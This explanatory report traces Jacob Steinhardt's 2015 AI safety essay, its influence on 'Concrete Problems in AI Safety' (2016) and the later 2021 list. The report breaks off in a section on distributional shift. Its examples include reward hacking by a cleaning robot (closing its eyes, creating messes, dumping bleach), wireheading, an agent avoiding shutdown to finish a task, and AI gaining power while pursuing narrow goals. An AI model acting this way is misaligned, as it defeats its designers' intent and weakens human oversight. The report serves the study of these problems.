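# Jacob Steinhardt's 2015 essay on AI safety and the "Concrete Problems" list of 2016

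## The 2015 essay and its argument

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a powerful system pursues a goal its makers did not intend. In 2015 the field was tiny, and few of its members were experts in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. One of those few, the Stanford doctoral student Jacob Steinhardt, posted *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* on his blog that June. He wrote it for other researchers and hoped they would set out their own views.

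A year later, Steinhardt and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of five problems that grew partly out of the essay. He also contributed to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which lists problems under four headings: withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering ML systems, and reducing the hazards of deployment. The essay is the oldest of the three and covers a wide range of topics, including drones and unemployment as well as algorithms.

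### The moment

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organization in Boston, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organizers wanted to find promising research directions and kept the press out so that people could speak freely. Sessions covered topics from labor markets to whether an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves ever faster, was science or fiction. The group photograph shows Steinhardt and four of the seven people he later thanked for comments on his draft: Paul Christiano, Luke Muehlhauser, Nate Soares and Howie Lempel.

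On 11 January, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced a public appeal for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter*, who eventually numbered more than 8,000 and included Steinhardt, held that such research could start at once. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, then gave the institute $10 million to fund the research, a large sum for the field. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of safe AI, took in $1,237,557 in 2014, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute spent about $1 million a year.

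The essay appeared while the Future of Life Institute was deciding which AI safety projects to fund. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, dates the final panel meeting to late June. The Open Philanthropy Project, a GiveWell grant-making venture that Steinhardt advised on science, had found more good proposals than the planned $6 million could cover, and added $1,186,000. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants shared about $7 million. Steinhardt received $88,050 for a summer school in applied rationality and cognition.

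Two research agendas already existed when Steinhardt wrote his essay. MIRI worked on problems that would remain even in simplified settings, such as unlimited computing power, and hoped to generalize later. Steinhardt had known MIRI's work for some time and had doubts about it. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) transcribes a meeting that year at which Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell told MIRI's leaders that he, Steinhardt and the researcher Dario Amodei often thought its strategy was bad. The Future of Life Institute's agenda, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted as *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), was much broader. It covered law and economics as well as technical work, which it divided into verification, validity, security and control. Steinhardt started instead with the everyday faults of models that learn from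 data.

### How a machine learns from data

Readers need a few basic terms to follow Steinhardt's argument. He, Amodei and another researcher, Chris Olah, explained these terms to Karnofsky in the spring of 2015. Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), are a good guide to how researchers in the field saw it at the time.

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Suppose that it is to read handwritten digits. The training data might be 10,000 images, each with a label that gives the correct digit. The computer treats an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and the model turns that list into ten probabilities, one for each digit. A loss function measures how far this output lies from the label. Training consists of small adjustments to the weights, each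 in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, repeated many times. In symbols, training looks for weights *w* that make the average

(1/n) × [L(f_w(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f_w(xₙ), yₙ)]

as small as possible, where each x is an image, each y its label, f_w(x) the model's output and L the loss. This is supervised learning. It works on new images so long as they come from the same distribution as the old ones, which is to say from the same kind of source with the same mix of cases.

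The quantity that a system is built to maximize is called its objective function. For the digit reader, it is the negative of the loss. In reinforcement learning, the system chooses actions instead of labels and receives numbers called rewards after its actions. Its objective is the total reward over the whole run, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, so an action can be worth taking for what it makes possible later. Putting gas in a car, for example, brings no reward itself but allows the drive. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, had combined this method with a neural network to reach human level on many Atari games. In both kinds of learning, a person writes the objective but not the resulting behavior, which the machine finds by searching for whatever scores well.

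### As much care as a bridge

Steinhardt defines AI as technology that can carry out tasks with little or no human guidance. He uses "advanced AI" for systems that can do much more complex and general tasks than any system of 2015, and "highly capable AI" for systems that outperform people in all or almost all domains. He argues that AI deserves the care that engineers give to other technologies, such as bridges, even in the short term. He answers "likely also yes" to whether it deserves further precautions in the long term. He says he does not want to cause alarm and expects AI to do humanity more good than harm.

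The case for ordinary care turns on a distinction between the software that does the learning and the model that comes out of it. Machine-learning researchers write good software, he says, and their open-source tools prove it. What the field lacks is a mature method for engineering the models themselves. These tend to be opaque: with hundreds of thousands of parameters, it is hard to see how a model arrives at a prediction. They are monolithic, with no separable parts that an engineer could check or replace without disturbing the rest. They are fragile, because performance can become arbitrarily bad once the data change. And they are poorly understood, in that theory seldom tells anyone beforehand whether a model will work in a new situation. (Opacity concerns the inner workings of the system at hand, poor understanding its future behavior.)

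Steinhardt did not expect his colleagues to dispute any of this, yet few of them were working on it. He wrote little about the causes in the essay, but his remarks in Open Philanthropy's notes suggest one. A student who hoped for a top academic job needed about 15 first-author papers, which favored tasks with ready-made data. Researchers also assumed that every paper should show one algorithm outperforming another on some measure. Accuracy suits such comparisons because it can be counted prediction by prediction, whereas transparency is a property of a whole model and had no agreed measure.

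### More care than a bridge

Steinhardt reserves extraordinary precautions for "global catastrophic" risks, which he defines as those that could materially affect a large fraction of the earth's population. An AI system that harms a few people is a legal liability, but perhaps not a reason for a major effort.

Steinhardt's threshold, affecting a large fraction of humanity in a material way, is lower than it sounds. A deep worldwide recession would meet it, and under a stricter reading one of his own examples, unemployment, would hardly qualify. The threshold also leaves a gap between isolated accidents and catastrophes. A fault that injures a few people at each of a million sites does as much harm as a catastrophe, though no single accident comes near the threshold.

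He sees five routes by which advanced or highly capable AI might clear it:

1. Cyber-attacks: a small group with AI tools could seize large numbers of internet-connected devices, cars included, and use them as weapons.
2. Autonomous weapons: small, cheap drones could let governments and terrorists strike from a distance in ways that are hard to detect or stop.
3. Mis-optimization: a highly capable AI could acquire great power, pursue too narrow a goal and harm people in the process.
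4. Unemployment: automation could remove jobs faster than governments can respond, and so unsettle societies across the world.
5. Opaque systems: people could hand over so much of government and the economy to systems they do not understand that they can no longer intervene.

The list reflects a more general worry. Steinhardt thought that AI would eventually outperform people at essentially everything, and he doubted that humanity would then keep a direct influence over its own future unless someone had taken specific steps to preserve it. He did not expect AI to reach that level soon.

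Steinhardt calls each of the five risks unlikely but not implausible, and still gives two reasons to worry. The first is that several unlikely risks may add up to a large one, especially if there are others that nobody has identified. The second is that a cluster of "near-misses" may be a sign of some underlying principle that makes AI dangerous.

Steinhardt offers no figures, but it is easy to check how the risks add up. If each of the five routes has a 3% chance of ending in catastrophe and they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. Five more unidentified risks of the same size would raise it to 26%. But the routes are unlikely to be independent, since all of them become more probable if AI advances quickly and institutions adapt slowly. For example, there might be a 10% chance that a shared cause gives every route a 21% chance of catastrophe,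 with each route otherwise having a 1% chance. Each route would still have a 3% chance overall.

| How the five risks are related | At least one happens | All five happen |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 14% | practically never |
| Shared cause, as above | 11% | 0.004% |
| All happen together or not at all | 3% | 3% |

Correlation therefore shrinks the total, in the extreme case to the size of a single risk, and makes the bad outcomes worse. It also puts Steinhardt's two reasons slightly at odds, because the total is large if the risks are mostly unrelated, while an underlying principle would link them. If such a principle exists, it is more useful to find out which world one lives in than to add up the risks. In the dangerous world of the example, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 69%.

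The result depends even more on the individual numbers. At 0.3% each, five independent risks come to 1.5%. The total is useful for deciding what to do only to the extent that one remedy addresses several risks. Research that makes a model's reasoning visible might help against mis-optimization and opaque systems, but it would do little for people who had lost their jobs to automation. The argument is a fair reason to look closely at AI as a whole, which is how Steinhardt uses it, but a weaker reason to take any particular precaution.

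### Why control would be hard

Steinhardt doubts that familiar methods can contain the large risks from AI. If they could, those risks would not require new science. One reason for his doubt is that machines learn facts from data far more easily than they learn values, and several of his research proposals are based on this point. His other reasons concern how a capable system would act, how fast it would change, and how many things people would ask it to do.

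AI may be "agent-like", choosing whole courses of action instead of only returning an output such as a label for a photograph. With ten options at each step, twenty steps allow 10²⁰ courses, more than any designer could examine. People's intuitions about how an AI will pursue a given goal may therefore be wrong. On this point Steinhardt refers to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that advanced agents would pursue certain intermediate aims under almost any system of values. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark give the example of a system that picks the best actions for completing a task, which has reason to avoid shutdown because shutdown would leave the task unfinished.

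The argument depends heavily on whether powerful AI will act as an agent. Karnofsky had argued in 2012 that tools that don't act as agents could plausibly come first and change the situation, and GiveWell counted this among the main uncertainties. Building such tools first would delay the problem more than remove it, since anyone who has an AI that gives excellent advice will be tempted to let it act.

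Rapid change in an AI's abilities would prevent engineers from learning by trial and error. Engineers normally test a design, repair what fails and test again, which works because the repaired design closely resembles the one that failed. An AI that learns from experience, and runs at a much higher serial speed than a brain, might change so much between tests that earlier results no longer describe it. Nobody knew how fast such change would be. GiveWell pointed to chess, where programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to surpassing every human. Fast computing also doesn't guarantee fast learning, because a machine that learns from the outside world has to wait for it to respond. But even without an overnight leap, trial and error would fail if abilities changed faster than engineers could test them.

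Another of Steinhardt's reasons is that an AI's work is open-ended. A bridge has few jobs, chiefly to stay up, and an engineer can make sure it does them by checking well-understood quantities such as tensile strength. People will want an AI to do a vast number of things, and Steinhardt sees no short list of measurable properties that would ensure safety across all of them. This is the strongest of his reasons because it doesn't depend on assumptions about agents or speed. Open-endedness also limits how much ordinary engineering can help, since an engineer has to know what a system is supposed to do.

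Not everyone accepts that AI is so different. Joshua Achiam, later head of mission alignment at OpenAI, wrote in 2021 that if developers adopted the safety practices common in other engineering professions, "we'll get there". The forum post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is partly a reply to him. It observes that almost nobody in alignment research treats writing a specification as the most important task. The practices Achiam favors are hard to apply without a specification.

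### Too early?

A common objection in 2015 was that it was too early to discuss AI safety and that the discussion would go better once the field had advanced. Steinhardt calls this "quite reasonable in the abstract". He replies that researchers already understand some of the risks fairly well, that some will arrive in the medium term, and that researchers can do useful work now, much of which would also make existing AI systems more usable.

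Others answered the objection with probabilities. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark recalled that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine". They compared safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down. The comparison shows why a remote danger can justify spending, but not that the spending would achieve anything yet, which was the harder part of the objection. GiveWell wrote that the most important work might be done later by other people, when the risks were closer and easier to understand, and that early efforts might prove redundant. It weighed this against the chance that the risks would arrive sooner and the years it takes to build a research field. One of the projects in the Future of Life Institute's grant round, under Owen Cotton-Barratt, was to model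 this choice between work on distant problems, which can wait until more people are available, and work on near ones, which has to happen now or not at all.

Steinhardt's reply has the advantage of not needing a forecast. If research on transparency improves today's products, it is worth doing whether or not highly capable AI ever arrives. But the reply covers only problems that current and future systems share. His remarks on academic incentives explain why universities would not do such work unasked, but the essay does not explain why companies would not.

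### Five directions and their neighbors

Steinhardt ends the essay with five research directions. In value learning, algorithms would infer what people want so that programmers do not have to specify it by hand. Weakly supervised learning deals with signals that are indirect, partial or wrong, such as the behavior of people who do not live up to their own values. Formal specification and verification involves stating precisely how a system should behave and then proving that it does. Work on transparency aims to make an AI's reasoning understandable to people. Strategic assessment and planning involves studying particular dangers, such as cyber-attacks and unemployment, and looking for dangers that everyone has missed.

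The choice of directions reflects Steinhardt's own research. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, one of the questions he was working on at the time was how to relax the supervision that a learning system receives and still get reliable estimates from it, which is close to the second direction. Fragility has no direction of its own, although he had called work on all four defects especially valuable. In August 2015 GiveWell quoted the essay at length and published a list of promising research areas that Amodei and Steinhardt had highlighted. This list filled the gap by including robustness to changes of context, alongside value learning and intelligible decisions, but it left out formal verification. Steinhardt was an adviser to GiveWell, so this was not an independent endorsement, but it shows how quickly the essay reached people with money to give.

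Steinhardt does not necessarily endorse MIRI's agenda or the Future of Life Institute's, but he calls both "a big step in the right direction". He asks everyone to justify their choice of problems so that the best arguments can win. He particularly wants to hear more from academics with expertise in machine learning.

Steinhardt partly disagrees with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had brought the subject to a wide public. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent machine could have no goal except making paperclips. Steinhardt paraphrases the thesis as saying that beliefs and values are independent of each other. He rejects it "in its strongest form" without saying why, but adds that his own argument about the difficulty of learning values often leads to similar conclusions. The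 strong thesis is a claim about all possible minds, so a single convincing link between intelligence and good values would refute it. Steinhardt's argument needs only the weaker claim that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad values, which could be true even if very intelligent beings had some tendency toward decency.

By late 2026, researchers have had eleven years to take up the problems in Steinhardt's essay. This report judges each problem by whether it has become a research program, meaning a sustained line of work with dedicated groups, shared measures of progress, and results that people use in real systems. Speech recognition met this standard in 2015. Laboratories such as Baidu's worked on it, researchers could compare word error rates, and people already had the products, though these were frustrating to use. Error rates were still about 30% in noisy surroundings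 and 6 to 7% in quiet ones, by Amodei's account to Open Philanthropy, so a program need not have solved its problem. A problem that still lacks all three marks after a decade has stalled, however many papers have been written about it. If a problem has only one or two, it matters which are missing, because a field with benchmarks but no users has a different difficulty from one where researchers cannot agree on what to measure. Strategic assessment produces forecasts and policies, so its results count as used when governments and developers use them to make decisions.

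## How closely the 2016 list follows the essay

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), the list that Steinhardt published with five colleagues, is about accidents. It defines an accident as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge when the designers of a machine-learning system choose the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other mistakes in building it. Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and John Schulman at OpenAI, then a young nonprofit laboratory. Christiano was at Berkeley and Steinhardt still at Stanford.

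### The cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems" uses the running example of an imaginary robot that cleans an office with ordinary tools. It sorts the robot's possible accidents by whether something goes wrong in choosing the objective, in checking that the robot meets it, or during learning.

When the objective is wrong, even a perfect learner with unlimited data will do harm. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, and a vase of water is in the way. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot will knock it over if that saves time. Amodei and colleagues call this a negative side effect. They look for a general penalty on change, because a designer can add a penalty for broken vases but cannot foresee everything else worth leaving alone. The crudest version subtracts d(s_t, s₀), the distance between the room's present state and its starting state, from the reward.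 A robot with that penalty would also resist changes that other people make. A better version compares the room with how it would be if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing can be harmful when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

A wrong objective can also contain a loophole, and exploiting it is called reward hacking. If the robot earns its reward whenever it sees no mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns a reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. Often the objective is a measure that tracks success only until a system optimizes it hard, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. For example, a designer might notice that the office gets cleaner as the robot uses more bleach, and reward it for using bleach. The robot can then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

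Scalable oversight is the problem designers face when they can recognize good behavior but it is impractical to check for it often. For example, the cleaning robot should throw out stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. It could ask everyone in the office about every object, but that might take them as much effort as cleaning up themselves. Amodei and colleagues suggest a form of reinforcement learning in which the system sees its reward only a small fraction of the time. Otherwise it has to rely on signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, and learn when they reliably predict the reward.

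Even with the right objective, a robot can do damage while it is still learning. Safe exploration means trying new mopping strategies without putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift matters when the robot moves from a factory to an office, where harsh cleaning materials that worked in the factory could do a lot of harm. A model learns from data with distribution p₀ and is then applied to data with a different distribution, p*. Amodei and colleagues want it to perform well on p* most of the time and to detect when it is performing badly.

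### The two texts side by side

The table sets each of the five problems beside the nearest passage in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*.

| Problem of 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | Steinhardt in 2015 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | models may "wrongly assume that their performance is good" | "arbitrarily poor performance when that distribution shifts" | Close |
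| Side effects | an objective that "ignores other aspects" of the environment | an AI could "pursue an overly narrow goal" | Partial |
| Scalable oversight | evaluation is "too expensive to do so frequently" | humans "are often incorrect about what they value" | Partial |
| Safe exploration | "exploratory moves with very bad repercussions" | "ruling out the usual process of trial-and-error" | Slight |
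| Reward hacking | a solution that "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent" | nothing | None |

Steinhardt's essay and "Concrete Problems" describe the same problem of distributional shift. Steinhardt's example is a program that picks out names in text, whose accuracy fell from 92% on one dataset to 58% on another that looked much the same. "Concrete Problems" adds that such failures can be silent. For example, a speech recognizer trained on clean recordings will transcribe noisy ones poorly but still assign high confidence to its output.

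Amodei and colleagues also examine several conditions under which a model might still work in a new setting, the kind of theory that Steinhardt had found missing. One is covariate shift, the assumption that the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for each input stays the same, or p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x). A designer can then weight each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x). If noisy recordings make up a tenth of the training data but half of the recordings in use, each noisy one gets a weight of 5 and each clean one a weight of 5/9. The weights become unreliable when the two distributions are far apart. Nobody can test the assumption without labels from the new setting, so a system that depends on it may fail without warning.

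In both the mis-optimization of Steinhardt's essay and the side effects of "Concrete Problems", a system optimizes one thing and damages whatever its objective omits. Mis-optimization requires a highly capable AI that has acquired great power, whereas a clumsy robot and a vase are enough for a side effect. The smaller case is much easier to study, but using it relies on the assumption that remedies for small robots will carry over to powerful systems.

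Scalable oversight and Steinhardt's weak supervision both deal with poor feedback, but in scalable oversight the right answer exists and takes a lot of effort to get, while in Steinhardt's problem people may be unable to give it at all because they are mistaken about their own values. Suppose people rate an outcome, and each rating has a random error of typical size 1 plus an error of 0.3 that everyone shares. The average of 100 ratings has a random error of about 0.1 but is still 0.3 too high, and more ratings would not remove that shared error. A designer who can get a few careful ratings without the shared error can use them to correct the others, which is roughly the situation in the 2016 paper. In Steinhardt's situation no such ratings exist, so the designer can remove the bias only by assuming something about how people err. "Concrete Problems" does touch on his problem under the name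 of distant supervision, which covers learning from noisy hints and from facts about the data as a whole.

The essay's link to safe exploration is mostly a matter of shared wording, since Steinhardt meant trial and error by engineers and Amodei and colleagues meant trial and error by the robot itself. Steinhardt also gives no example of reward hacking, in which a system gets the score without doing the task. Every harm he attributes to a narrow goal comes from a system that actually achieves that goal.

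### What the definition of an accident left out

Most of Steinhardt's five routes to catastrophe are not accidents under the 2016 definition, and only mis-optimization clearly fits it. Someone who uses AI for a cyber-attack gets the behavior they wanted. Mass unemployment follows from systems that work as intended, and an autonomous weapon causes an accident only when it malfunctions.

The other subjects appear near the end of the paper, in a list of related problems: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Security is about protecting AI systems from attacks, such as tricking a face-recognition system. Abuse is the use of AI to attack others, as when a criminal trains a "smart hacker" system. Policy includes the economic consequences that Steinhardt had discussed under unemployment. Amodei and colleagues write that research on all these problems has "both urgency and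 great promise", but they give each only one question and a few references.

Transparency is an odd item on that list, because opacity makes accidents harder to foresee, Steinhardt had made transparency a research direction of its own, and Olah had worked extensively on making the insides of neural networks visible. It is probably there because "Concrete Problems" sorts problems by where a fault arises, and transparency is a way to find faults of every kind. The main text mentions it in passing, for instance in the suggestion that a system which rarely sees its reward would benefit from making its behavior easy for people to judge.

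Similarly, "Concrete Problems" presents Steinhardt's first direction, value learning (inferring what people want from what they do), as a possible remedy for side effects, reward hacking and dangerous exploration, but never as a problem in its own right. His complaint that models are monolithic is reflected in its proposal for machine learning "with contracts", in which each component would come with a clear statement of what it guarantees and under which conditions, as components of ordinary software do. The usual contract in 2016 held only when the data in use matched the training data, a condition that is rare in practice and hard to check.

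The 2016 list scales back formal verification more than any other part of the essay. Steinhardt had wanted proofs about whole systems, though he admitted that nobody knew how to state even "transcribes speech well" in a formal language. "Concrete Problems" recommends verification, or practical testing, for parts of a system as part of careful engineering against reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues hope that engineers might build a small, highly reliable "core" agent that keeps the rest of the system behaving properly. They praise a successful effort to verify the federal aircraft collision avoidance system, but say that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning. For speech, they propose a recognizer that may make mistakes on unfamiliar voices but accurately estimates how likely it is to be wrong. This goal is more modest than a full specification, and researchers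 can measure the accuracy of the estimates without first defining good transcription in logic.

### Where the new material came from

Much of what the paper contains beyond the essay can be traced to earlier work. For side effects, Amodei and colleagues point to an informal discussion of "low impact agents" by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who in 2012 posted an appeal for help with the mathematics of reduced impact. The penalty on change is a related idea. They also take from outside AI safety the idea of penalizing an agent's influence as well as its effects, so that the robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water there. Information theory offers a measure of influence called empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's choice of actions can determine what happens next. The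 paper shows that this measure falls short, because a button that cuts the power to a million homes has two settings and so counts as one bit of influence, the same as a desk lamp's switch.

"Concrete Problems" credits Christiano, one of its coauthors, as a source for scalable oversight. According to a footnote, its discussion of rarely seen rewards "draws heavily on an informal essay" from his blog, AI Control. Steinhardt's essay cites Christiano three times, so both texts draw on his posts.

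The section on reward hacking draws on the most varied earlier work. Theorists of very advanced AI had studied "wireheading", in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, and in 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had described a "delusion box" that lets an agent falsify its own perceptions. Engineers had seen feedback loops in online advertising, where a system that displays popular ads in larger type makes them more popular still. Experiments with artificial evolution had produced a circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead worked as a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. "Concrete Problems" added the claim that these cases have general causes, such as goals that a system can only partly observe, and that researchers can study those causes instead of blaming each designer for a careless objective.

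Safe exploration was already an established research topic. "Concrete Problems" describes it as arguably the most studied of the five problems and cites two thorough reviews.

### Did the essay shape the list?

The two texts could share concerns without sharing categories, and they could share both without the essay having shaped the list.

Steinhardt's essay and "Concrete Problems" both describe models that break when the data change, goals that leave out things people care about, and feedback that reflects human wishes imperfectly. Steinhardt was also concerned about systems that act as agents in open-ended domains. Amodei and colleagues were concerned about similar trends, including reinforcement learning, more complex environments, and growing autonomy as systems go from making recommendations to controlling industrial processes.

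Steinhardt's research directions are mostly methods, such as verification and transparency, while the five problems in "Concrete Problems" are types of failure. Transparency research can be used to catch reward hacking, for example, so the two lists don't match item by item. Steinhardt's technical hope for weak supervision, "guaranteed recovery of indirectly observed parameters", is closest to the 2016 discussion of distributional shift, which covers models that make assumptions about only part of the data and can still recover the right parameters. That discussion cites work by Steinhardt and his adviser, Percy Liang, on estimating a model's error rate on new data without labels.

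The direct evidence of the essay's influence is two citations in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Amodei and colleagues first cite the essay for the view that harmful and unexpected results, a danger in any engineering discipline, may be "particularly important to address when building AI systems". They cite it again when discussing related efforts, where they mention that two of them, Steinhardt and Christiano, had written informally about AI safety and that "these postings provided inspiration for parts of the present document". This is a clear acknowledgment from people who knew, but they don't identify the parts. Neither citation is attached to any of the five problems, whereas they credit Armstrong and Christiano with particular ideas. The two bibliographies also overlap little. Apart from Christiano's posts, five of the works Steinhardt cites are among the paper's 170 references, and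 these include obvious choices such as the Future of Life Institute's research priorities.

The people involved in the two texts overlapped far more than the references did. Steinhardt was an author of both and could contribute his ideas directly. Christiano, Karnofsky and the philosopher Nick Beckstead had all commented on a draft of the essay, and Karnofsky and Beckstead are thanked in the 2016 paper for helpful discussions. Karnofsky (2016), in a blog post also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describes four of the paper's six authors as "friends and technical advisors" of the Open Philanthropy Project. In a group this small, similar views do not show that the list came from the essay.

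Three of the six, Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt, had discussed some of these topics two to three months before Steinhardt posted the essay. Open Philanthropy's notes on the conversations date from 21 March and 28 April 2015. The notes mention calibration, which means that predictions made with 80% confidence come true about 80% of the time. They list three areas likely to grow in importance: systems that act in the world, learning from few labels, and data whose distribution changes. They also describe reducing the risks of AI as a goal that industry might neglect. The notes don't present any of the five problems as a safety problem, and nobody in them proposes a list. But the conversations make it hard to credit the essay with introducing Olah and Amodei to the subject.

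Distributional shift is the closest match in the table, but it also has the best evidence of a separate origin. In Conn's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Amodei traces his interest in safety to speech recognizers that did well with clean, unaccented American speech and terribly with accents or noise. At Google, an image classifier's offensive labels for photographs of Black people strengthened his concern. Speech is also the paper's main example of shift, and the name-finding program from Steinhardt's essay does not appear there.

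In the interview, Amodei also explains why he wrote the paper. He had four or five kinds of failure in mind and found that the research on them was scattered across fields whose researchers took little notice of each other's work. He had also read Bostrom and the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work on smarter-than-human AI he considered thought-provoking but too remote from existing systems. He wanted to fill the "middle space" by reviewing past work and setting an agenda for the future. He describes Steinhardt as a collaborator but does not mention the essay.

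Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In a recorded conversation among its founders, Amodei recalled that the paper began as a way of procrastinating on another project. He and Olah decided to write down some open problems and connect them to the machine learning of the day. In the same conversation, Olah called it "almost a kind of political project". Many researchers did not take safety seriously, so the aim was to collect problems they would accept as reasonable, often ones already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. Olah talked to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publication.

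This purpose explains the contents of the list better than the essay does. It accounts for why the list includes safe exploration, which Steinhardt had barely touched but which was a respectable topic with a large literature, and why it omits disaster scenarios. Such memories are incomplete, and the two men who started the project would naturally remember their own part best. Still, all the evidence is consistent with the essay being one of several inspirations for a list that Amodei and Olah planned.

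### From catastrophes to experiments

Steinhardt had reserved extraordinary precautions for global catastrophes, while "Concrete Problems" starts with small accidents. It calls these "a very concrete threat", worth preventing for their own sake and because they could make the public lose trust in automated systems. It describes larger accidents as "more difficult to gauge". It argues that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that invoking them can lead to imprecise speculation.

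The change was smaller than it sounds. Half of Steinhardt's essay was already about ordinary engineering, and the 2016 paper in effect treats concerns from the other half, about catastrophic risks, as ordinary engineering problems. Its authors still expected the problems to grow as systems became more powerful. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

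The new framing also gave researchers something to do on Monday morning. For every problem Amodei and colleagues propose experiments, which the essay lacks:

- Side effects: an agent moves a block through a room of vases that the experimenters rearrange for every attempt, with no instruction to avoid them.
- Reward hacking: an agent learns in a simulated world where it could distort its own perceptions, a more natural version of the delusion box.
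- Scalable oversight: an agent learns to balance a pole while seeing its reward in only 10% of attempts, and then moves on to Atari games.
- Safe exploration: agents face a collection of toy worlds with many different pitfalls, regular enough that a clever agent could predict them.
- Distributional shift: a speech recognizer learns from a standard dataset and has to keep its confidence accurate on noisy and accented speech.

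Each experiment yields a number that another laboratory can try to beat, which suited a field that rewarded such comparisons. The experiments also let people who disagreed about superintelligence work on the same problem. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei still defended this approach, holding that the research most valuable for safety also has substantial value for present problems and that people can pursue it like any other machine learning. Steinhardt had made much the same argument in answering the objection that safety research was premature.

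The strategy appealed to readers with quite different priorities. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a milestone and thought its problems relevant to both near-term and long-term safety, though she had given feedback on it and was hardly neutral. MIRI, whose own work the paper describes as more philosophical, called it "a very promising new AI safety research agenda" in its newsletter and noted coverage by Bloomberg, The Verge and MIT Technology Review.

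However, a problem that fits into a toy world may not be the most important one. Olah told his fellow founders at Anthropic that the list had not held up that well and that its contents were "not really the right problems". He still valued it as a "consensus-building exercise" that had persuaded people there was something real to take seriously. Later use of the list's vocabulary suggests a milder verdict. Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley* (2021), the page for a podcast interview, lists Steinhardt's research directions as robustness, reward specification and reward hacking, and scalable alignment. These include reward hacking, the only problem on the 2016 list that is absent from his 2015 essay.

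### The list of 2021

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, to which Steinhardt contributed in 2021, brought back some of the essay's breadth. It puts distributional shift under the heading of withstanding hazards, alongside deliberate attacks on models, which the 2016 paper had listed only among related problems. Its heading on steering ML systems combines a theme from 2015, the difficulty of putting human values into an objective, with one from 2016, the tendency of systems to game the objective they have. The heading on deployment hazards covers issues outside the model itself, including the use of machine learning to defend computers against cyber-attacks. Safe exploration is no longer a separate problem, and unemployment did not return as one.

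## Models that fail when the data change

Steinhardt's complaints that models are fragile and poorly understood raise two questions about any model used outside the setting it was trained in. The first is robustness, or whether the model still works, and the second is failure detection, or whether anyone can tell when it doesn't. Both questions concern ordinary changes of setting, not the tiny alterations to an input that formal proofs of robustness address. A medical program that fails on children is fragile, but it does little harm if it refers every child to a doctor. A more robust program that is right about most children can still hurt the others if it gives no sign of its mistakes. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues also treated the two questions separately, under the names "Robustness" and "Monitoring".

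The example in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* of a name-finding program whose accuracy fell from 92% to 58% comes from *Domain Adaptation for Statistical Classifiers* (Daumé and Marcu, 2011). Researchers wanted programs for email, meetings and biomedical papers, but most of the text that had been labeled, at a cost of millions of dollars, was news, especially from the Wall Street Journal. Daumé and Marcu treat each kind of text as a mixture of general language and language peculiar to it. For example, "the" is a determiner everywhere, but "monitor" is almost always a verb in the Wall Street Journal and usually a noun in technical documentation. Their method separates the two parts using a few labeled examples from the new domain, so it helps only people who already know that the data have changed and can pay for labels.

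### Reweighting the old data

The 2016 list discussed importance weighting, which needs no labels from the new setting. Suppose a program that detects pedestrians is right in 95% of cases by day and 50% by night. If nine tenths of its cases come by day, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. If nine tenths come by night, the same program's accuracy is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 50% = 54.5%.

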